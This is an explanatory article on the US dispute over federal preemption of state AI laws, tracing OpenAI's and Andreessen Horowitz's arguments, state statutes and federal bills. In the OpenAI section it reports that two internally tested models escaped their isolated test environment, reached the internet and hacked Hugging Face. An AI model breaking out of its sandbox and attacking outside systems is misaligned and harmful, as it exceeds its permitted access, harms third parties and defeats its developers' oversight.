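# OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

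## Federal preemption and the state AI laws it would override

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. In American AI policy, the term refers to a dispute, running since 2025, over whether Congress or the states should write the main rules for companies that build AI. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) have all argued for Congress. They object to what advocates of preemption usually call a "patchwork" of many differing state laws that apply to the same product. They have not always wanted the same federal rules, and OpenAI's position changed considerably in 2026.

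As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted the preemption of state AI laws that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta are asking for. It has tried several times, and the proposed terms have changed considerably since the first attempt.

### How preemption works

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to apply them over conflicting state law. In express preemption, which the AI bills described below rely on, Congress writes a clause that names the kind of state law it displaces. Even without such a clause, courts can infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws at once, when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it occupies a whole field. These fields tend to be narrower than the word suggests.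 In *AI Federalism*, the legal researcher Bullock (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on building and operating plants but left in place many other state laws about the same plants.

A federal statute can set a floor, which every company must meet but states can raise, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal law does. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and one state wanted the report within 72 hours. With a floor, companies would have to report to that state within 72 hours; with a ceiling, the 15-day deadline would apply everywhere. Much of the dispute is about this difference. Companies that want a single national rulebook need a ceiling, because a floor would leave in place the strict state laws that companies complain about most.

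A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing certain AI laws for a fixed period, whether or not Congress enacts anything in their place. Congress has preempted state rules without replacing them before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services while Congress cut back federal regulation of the same things. But Bullock points out that the act affected a narrow and well-understood set of laws. States continued to license pilots, zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. Congress preempted state law on medical devices much more broadly, but it also built an intricate federal regulatory system for them. Bullock concludes that the reach of preemption should match the reach of the federal policy that comes with it. He also acknowledges that premature regulation can lock in a bad approach, and that a polarized Congress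 may struggle with the slow, piecemeal division of authority that worked for airplanes and electricity.

A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, because an order instructs the executive branch and has no power of its own over the states under the Supremacy Clause. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only where Congress has delegated them the authority. A president can use an order to direct federal lawyers to sue states, attach conditions to grants where the underlying statute allows it, and ask agencies to write rules. Courts then decide whether to strike down a state law.

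### What the state laws require

The number of "state AI laws" depends heavily on whether one counts bills or statutes. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills touching on AI in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year, many of them on subjects far from model safety, such as state agencies' use of automated tools. Bullock judged in late 2025 that the vast majority of the bills that pass put no meaningful burden on AI developers.

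The federal debate centers on a few state laws. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted statutes on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares these statutes. Colorado's law instead concerns discrimination.

| Measure | Main requirements | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
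| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, a way to shut a model down, yearly outside audits and exposure to suits by the state attorney general, for models costing over $100 million to train | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, a public report with each new frontier model, reports of critical safety incidents to the state, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
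| New York RAISE Act | Transparency and incident-reporting duties close to SB 53's, with some rulemaking power for the state's financial regulator | Enacted December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties close to SB 53's, plus independent third-party audits | Enacted 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending; impact assessments | Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
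| Colorado SB 189 | Lighter duties, built mainly on notice to the people affected | Signed May 14, 2026 |

The three frontier laws require disclosure more than any particular level of safety. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers each required heading and contains very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework describes its precautions in cursory terms. Illinois's audit requirement is stricter on paper, but the developer pays the auditor and the statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under a federal law, the US Commerce Department could write and enforce standards that no state agency has the capacity for. This seems to be one of the better arguments for such a law, and it has little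 to do with the patchwork of state laws.

xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement before a court had ruled on either suit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The litigation therefore didn't settle whether a state may pass a law like the original. The suits may have hastened the rewrite, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once in 2025 under pressure from business. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement drops many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

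### The federal attempts

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without setting any federal rules. As opposition grew, its backers renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws (those that do not single out AI), cut the term to five years and made it a condition of new federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. The margin overstates the opposition in principle, since Ted Cruz of Texas, the provision's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to strike it once he had lost.

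Republicans tried again on November 20, 2025, through the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Four days later they had published no text, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell which laws the proposal would displace or what it would give in return. On November 26, House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers that they strongly opposed any moratorium in the defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The version that became law in December contained no moratorium.

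President Trump had meanwhile demanded "one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which, for the reasons above, displaced no state law. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and he is plainly right on the constitutional point. The order still matters because lawsuits and the loss of federal money can push a legislature to change course even when no court has overruled it.

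The Federal Trade Commission followed on July 1, 2026 with a proposed policy statement, in which it argued that federal law impliedly preempts a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law either. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

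The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of state rules. It also made proposals on subjects such as child safety. EPIC called the framework light on protection. Congress has not enacted the recommendations, so they do not override any state laws.

On June 4, 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more substantial trade in a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate its use, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish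 frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Federally licensed private auditors would judge whether the precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would run the system, with authorized funding of $100 million a year, up from $15 million. State attorneys general could help enforce it.

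The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), listed the state laws the draft would override. The draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and it would preempt a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

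Bullock thought the draft would override more state laws than that. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and courts have often judged comparable clauses by what a state law does rather than how it is labeled. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain meat was preempted because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Bullock argued that, by the same logic, the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt state rules on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. He worried even more about future laws that states would be unable to pass until the clause expired. He considered the federal half of the draft the best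 framework anyone had proposed, but he thought the draft as a whole was a net loss as written.

Others objected to the trade itself. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that they included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, which suggests that resistance in the states is bipartisan.

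The sponsors narrowed the clause and introduced the result in July 2026 as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people that use AI, their protections for minors, and control of their own purchasing. The bill would override the core of the three frontier laws. Colorado's SB 189 would apparently survive because it doesn't address catastrophic risk. The bill is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had said would win over many of the draft's opponents.

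The narrower clause, Section 9, has no expiry date. The June draft had a three-year limit, which Trahan's office defended as a way to keep Congress engaged. The bill also does not define "new" obligations. It bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing statutes, but California could argue that duties already in force under SB 53 are not new. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

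In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published the bill's text.

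### After the midterms

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Democrats will still have to bargain, since most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and they will need Republicans to reach that number. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

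Negotiations have moved toward a federal minimum that states could exceed. On November 19, Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The three released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

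Trahan changed her position on the same day in November. Her new summary of the FRONTIER Act calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast raised the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. A state law could be stricter than the federal one in one respect and weaker in another, for example if it required faster incident reports but from fewer companies.

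## OpenAI's proposals, from voluntary cooperation to mandatory federal rules

OpenAI made its case for preemption to the White House in March 2025, two months before the House passed its moratorium. It proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for protection from certain state laws. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules and endorsing state bills in the meantime. It still supports preemption, but now as part of a federal law that makes safety rules mandatory.

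### The March 2025 submission

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on March 13 with proposals that began with preemption.

Companies would tell the government about their models' risks and capabilities and could test the models at federal agencies' secure sites. They would do this through a single "front door", which the Commerce Department would oversee, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Both large companies and startups would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

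In return they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. They would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example was California's SB 1047. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. The White House could probably have created the front door by itself, but it could not have provided the protection from state law that gave the chapter its title.

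The intended scope of that protection is unclear. At one point Lehane offered companies relief from all "781 and counting" AI bills then pending in the states, but the specific proposal covers only frontier model security and only "participating companies". On that reading, preemption would be a reward for cooperating, and companies that stayed out would remain subject to state law. The House moratorium would have protected every developer, whether or not it cooperated.

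### Bill counts, federal expertise and China

The figure of 781 is weak evidence of a burden because it counts proposals, and few state AI bills become law. When Lehane wrote, no state had a frontier safety law in force, and Newsom had already vetoed the one bill Lehane named. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) raised the count to 1,000 but made a more careful claim, that "some subset" of the bills could slow innovation without improving safety. Lehane was right that frontier laws were coming, but the three that followed closely resemble one another, so the patchwork of frontier laws has so far been mild.

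His argument from federal expertise is better. Someone checking whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon needs secret knowledge that no state has. But this is mainly an argument for federal testing. The state frontier laws mostly require disclosure, and California can receive an incident report without classified intelligence. Federal agencies are also not fully ready to do this testing. Using classified material in model evaluations would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology. The federal government also had not settled which agency should do the work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI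 wanted the civilian CAISI.

The submission also lists state AI laws among China's strategic advantages. Lehane argued that states can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so American companies would bear most of the cost of compliance. He added that the laws might reduce the training data available to American developers. He thought the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a measure of the competition.

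The premise about enforcement is plausible, since California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco but has little hold over a Chinese lab whose model Americans download for free. A federal law would have much the same problem, because an audit requirement passed by Congress would also be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against DeepSeek. The argument therefore counts against binding AI rules in general, and only the extra cost of complying with several different laws at once is specific to the states. Lehane gave no estimate of that cost. He wrote that state laws "could" impose burdens that "may" hurt competitiveness. That might be true of a law as demanding as SB 1047, but publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents seems unlikely to slow a leading lab enough to matter in a race with China.

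### The objection to a voluntary scheme

A company that joined the March 2025 scheme would have been exempt from state duties on frontier security without taking on any federal duty. Lehane proposed no penalty for withholding information or leaving the scheme. California legislators were already trying to do the opposite with SB 53, which Senator Wiener's office presented as a way to turn voluntary safety commitments, such as those made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, into law, so that every large developer would face the same enforceable requirements.

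Lehane (2025) argued in OpenAI's August 11, 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, that national bodies could carry out safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do". A state that cared about safety, he argued, should therefore reward companies for working with them. This is a reasonable point about the quality of the tests, but it doesn't address a company that declines to be tested or releases a model despite a bad result. OpenAI has since dropped the position. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

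### From the Newsom letter to reverse federalism

Under the letter's proposal, California would keep its own law but treat a frontier developer as compliant if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The code sets out how developers can meet the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it had already committed to evaluations with CAISI, so it would have qualified by either route. The federal route could have been very easy, because Lehane did not say what an agreement would have to contain. The European route seems inconsistent with the March submission, in which he had complained that some state bills copied EU regulation.

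California enacted SB 53 and New York followed with the RAISE Act. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was calling its new approach "reverse federalism." In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane described this as getting several big states to copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard. He took the model from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, but Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules.

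Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that sponsored SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047. He said it had then pressed New York's governor to water down the RAISE Act until it resembled California's law. OpenAI had also subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one party had engineered the governor's decisions. Calvin was surprised when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that added mandatory outside audits, because he had expected it to push for a copy of the California and New York laws.

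In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that each state law should require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that anything more risked "policy creep" and a patchwork that would drain developers' resources, especially at small companies. He also warned states against "mission creep" into national security and highly technical reviews. So reverse federalism gives states a part in frontier safety, but OpenAI would like their laws to be roughly the same.

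### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, sets out the federal law that these state laws are supposed to lead to. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the development of better AI. They would also have to publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report critical incidents, secure their unreleased models and protect whistleblowers. Companies that failed to comply would face enforceable consequences, and the law would include no blanket exemption from liability.

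Once this framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". This would make the federal rules a ceiling, but only for frontier safety. States could still legislate in other areas, and OpenAI gives youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education as examples.

Khan worries most about timing. Congress can preempt state laws the day it passes a statute, but CAISI would need years to develop the evaluation methods, and the country has no real pool of qualified auditors. State duties would therefore end before the federal ones worked. OpenAI's wording partly addresses this, since preemption is supposed to follow once the federal framework is "in place". But that could simply mean enacted, and the blueprint delays mandatory evaluations until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping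 each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

Khan also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the term. If Congress left "the same frontier safety risks" equally vague, the courts would have to decide which state laws survived. CAISI would also develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies it was measuring, which Khan thinks would give industry more lasting influence than the statute itself.

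The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not stop the release. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest, and Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She grants that there is a legitimate case against letting one government office block a company's product. But for catastrophic risks, she calls CAISI's lack of that power the weakest point in the design, because liability after a disaster does not undo it. Eight days later Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release.

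### The turn to mandatory rules

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. SB 53 did not require this, because the incident fell outside the law's rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

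The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Chen (2026) reported on August 22 in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor their models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, tied the request to the company's security failures.

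On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. Until then, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on designating independent organizations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
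- SB 1119, on protecting minors who use companion chatbots, which OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026) had already supported in a letter to Newsom on August 28
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes

On SB 813, OpenAI still preferred federal rules for independent assessments, but it now accepted that California could act before the federal government.

Lehane attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, citing the capabilities of OpenAI's model Astra and early evidence that AI was accelerating AI research. He said that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some of the bills. He also changed his argument about China. In March 2025 he had argued that compliance burdens would help China, but he now wrote that America's technical lead would matter little if people did not trust the technology enough to adopt it, and that safeguards would help secure that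 trust.

Critics doubted OpenAI's motive. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that a rich lab already does everything the rules would require, so they would cost it little, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The article also noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions against AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, discussed OpenAI's state campaign alongside its president's funding of a super PAC that supports preempting state laws.

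The complaint about smaller companies is only partly fair. Lehane wanted the duties to apply to a "handful" of well-resourced labs and to exempt startups. But Khan had already observed that the blueprint's audits and evaluations would work like a tollbooth for a startup that grew into the frontier tier, and OpenAI had not said where that tier begins. The objection that responsible companies already follow the rules is also weak, because a legal duty matters when a company would like to stop following them.

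Both explanations for OpenAI's change of position seem partly right. OpenAI turned to the states after Congress had failed to preempt them, and Lehane told Politico that regulation was always going to come in those states and the only question was "what kind". New capabilities aren't needed to explain that turn. They do more to explain why OpenAI asked in August and September for duties that no state had imposed, soon after an incident that those duties would have covered.

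### Since September

On September 15 Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for such a federal mandate, although the June blueprint had already proposed yearly audits. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI's chief executive had promised to slow AI development without waiting for Congress. OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself.

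Just before the midterms, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that OpenAI would soon propose "speed limits", meaning new mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. OpenAI does not appear to have published the details by early December. VandeHei and Allen listed four sets of proposals. None included preemption, and one included new state legislation on data centers. In a memo that Politico published on November 2, Lehane again used the China argument, this time against a moratorium on data centers. He warned that the United States could lose its lead for lack of computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reported that he also cited polling in which 66% of voters supported continued AI development, most of them with stronger safeguards, and 24% favored a pause.

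### What changed between the two versions

| Question | March 2025 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the duties bind companies? | No; companies take part if they wish | Yes, for developers of the most capable models |
| Which state laws fall? | Laws on frontier model security, for companies that take part | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks", once a federal framework is in place |
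| What do states keep? | The preemption chapter does not specify | Subjects beyond frontier safety, such as youth protection and energy; frontier safety as well until Congress acts |
| Could a federal body block a release? | No | No; CAISI evaluates and recommends |

OpenAI's position has changed most on whether duties should be mandatory and least on whether the government could block a release. In September Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose giving any agency the power to enforce a stop. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce such a power, so OpenAI's support for "parts" of that bill leaves open whether it supports that provision.

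Under the March 2025 proposal, OpenAI could have chosen whether to report the Hugging Face attack through the federal front door, and the government would have protected any information OpenAI shared. No state could have used a frontier security law to demand a report from a participating company. Hugging Face would have had no right to be told about the attack except under general laws, such as those on data breaches.

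The June 2026 blueprint would require reporting of critical safety incidents, but only those "involving deployed models". OpenAI was still testing the two models internally, so its proposal, published less than two months before the attack, would arguably not have covered it. SB 53's reporting duty did not cover it either.

The September version would close that gap by requiring a developer to give "prompt written notice" to the affected party when a model, during development or evaluation, broke through another organization's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Hugging Face. It is less clear whether OpenAI would also have had to tell the government, because Lehane wrote that the company was still working out which incidents a federal reporting rule should cover.

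Khan points out that a working rule would need a definition of an incident, a deadline, a named recipient and protection for confidential details. These can take a long time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. If Congress preempted SB 53 before settling the same questions for AI, it would replace a narrow reporting duty that is in force with a broader one that nobody could yet apply.

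## Andreessen Horowitz's argument that state AI laws hurt startups

OpenAI argues for preemption as a company that builds frontier models, while Andreessen Horowitz argues for it on behalf of much smaller startups and their founders, which it calls "Little Tech." In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025), who run its AI policy and government affairs teams, say the firm wants rules on harmful uses of AI instead of on how developers build models, freedom for open models (which anyone can download and adapt), and separate roles for Washington and the states.

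### Why a patchwork would favor large companies

Perault (2025) made the basic argument in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, published in February 2025, three months before the House passed its moratorium. To comply with a new state law, a company needs a lawyer to read it and perhaps engineers to change the product. This work costs much the same whether the company is large or small. A large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can spare a few engineers, but a startup may have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers away from the product it is trying to sell. Each state with a different rule adds to the work. Perault concludes that a patchwork of state laws would burden large platforms but could "cripple Little Tech", which would leave less competition at home and more room for foreign developers such as DeepSeek.

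Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with one state AI law costs $200,000. That is 1% of yearly revenue for a startup that takes in $20 million, and 0.001% for a company that takes in $20 billion. Ten laws, each needing separate work, would cost the startup 10% of its revenue and the large company 0.01%. But if nine of the laws copy the tenth, the startup can reuse most of its work, and the cost stays much closer to 1%. Andreessen Horowitz's argument therefore depends on how much the laws differ and whether they apply to the startup.

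Large companies oppose the patchwork of state laws too, which is a little awkward for this argument. OpenAI and Meta want preemption, and the trade group CCIA was still pressing for a single national rulebook in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Perault's explanation is that large companies find a patchwork costly and inconvenient but can manage it. That is plausible, since a cost can hurt every company and still hurt small ones more. But if the patchwork does protect large companies from competition, they don't seem to value that protection very much.

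### Regulating use, not development

Perault wants lawmakers to regulate the use of AI "rather than its development", and divides the work between Congress and the states accordingly. Congress would write any laws on the design, construction and performance of models, and on liability for content and intellectual property. Federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission would lead enforcement of those laws. States would apply their existing laws on crime, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust to people who use AI to do harm. They would also keep their traditional role in areas such as insurance, and could run "sandboxes", in which companies temporarily test products under modified rules. Perault also saw some merit in a moratorium on state AI laws while researchers gathered evidence.

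One reason for this division is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state that regulates training regulates it for everyone. Another is that a general law, such as one against fraud, still works when the technology changes, while a law that names specific technologies can become outdated. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) cites a 1998 child safety law that lists fax as a way for parents to give consent.

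The rule works less well when nobody has misused the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer had them. Hacking laws mostly punish people who break in on purpose, so they are poorly suited to a developer whose model escaped. Punishment also cannot undo a catastrophe, as Khan said of liability. Use and development are hard to separate in practice, too, as Bullock's example of rules on children's chatbots showed.

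### The federal roadmap

Andreessen Horowitz put its proposals in one place with a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. It published the roadmap on December 17, 2025, the Wednesday after President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, going by the account in The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. Much of it concerns federal spending on research, training and computing power. It would place these duties on companies:

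- Developers of base models, the general models that other companies build products on, would publish a short list of "AI model facts". These are who built the model, its release date and the period its training data covers, its intended uses and types of input and output, its languages, and its license or terms of service.
- AI services would exclude children under 13 unless a parent consented. Where a provider knows that a user is between 13 and 17, it would offer parental controls and tell the user that the system is not a human or a licensed professional.
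- Providers would need protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, including how the system will refuse to help with self-harm and refer people to crisis services.

Developers of "less powerful" models would not have to publish the model facts, but a16z does not say which models qualify. It suggests that a federal office test what models can do in areas such as biological weapons and evading human control. It does not propose that developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents.

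The model facts closely resemble what California already requires of smaller frontier developers. SB 53 makes them publish a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. a16z therefore seems to object less to this kind of disclosure than to states requiring it and to the state laws' heavier duties, most of which apply only to large companies. a16z's proposed requirement could cover more startups than California's, depending on how Congress defined "less powerful".

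The roadmap is vaguer about what states could no longer do. Congress would "expressly" take the lead on AI development, and safe harbors would protect the states' power to regulate use and hear injury claims. That implies a ban on state rules about how developers build models, but a16z offers no wording for one and leaves unclear whether, for example, a duty to publish a safety framework would count as regulating development. Allon Kedem, an appellate lawyer, had told Perault in a16z's *Preemption, Explained* that Congress should be clear that it intends to preempt state laws, because courts start by presuming that states may write their own.

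### The Dormant Commerce Clause

Andreessen Horowitz also argues that the Constitution already forbids some state AI laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read this as also limiting the states, a doctrine known as the Dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, place excessive burdens on interstate commerce, or regulate commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledge that few AI bills discriminate in this way, so they rely on the other two limits.

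Courts judge excessive burdens with a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits, so a law can still survive if its burden only somewhat outweighs those benefits.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) shows how hard it is to win under this test. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The Supreme Court ruled for California even though the ban was estimated to raise producers' costs by 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total. Perault and Ramaswamy stress that producers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there, and that they could pass at least some of the cost on to consumers.

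The decision left the test in place, since six justices, including the four dissenters, wanted to keep it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial but sided with California because she doubted that judges could weigh it against animal welfare. A challenger might therefore have won five votes on that Court by showing a large burden in a case where judges felt able to measure the law's benefits.

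Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI startups lack the pork producers' choices:

- **Leaving the state.** A developer cannot be sure that nobody will use its model in New York, and the developer of an open model has no means of preventing it. This is a real difference from pork.
- **Passing on the cost.** Many AI products are free, so there is no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might treat free access as just a preferred way of doing business, which *Ross* does not protect.
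- **Separating operations.** A developer cannot publish a safety framework that covers only its risks in one state. But it doesn't need to. A pork producer needs separate barns and supply chains to treat California differently, whereas a developer can put one document on its website for everybody.

They also say the benefits are small, because the RAISE Act and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, require paperwork and contain no provision that strengthens protection against unsafe AI. This was wrong about the RAISE Act as it stood when they wrote. By their own account, it required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk and could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, dropped both provisions, so the criticism about paperwork fits it better. But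 the amendment also removed what Perault and Ramaswamy had called the bigger threat to startups, the possibility that New York would block a release.

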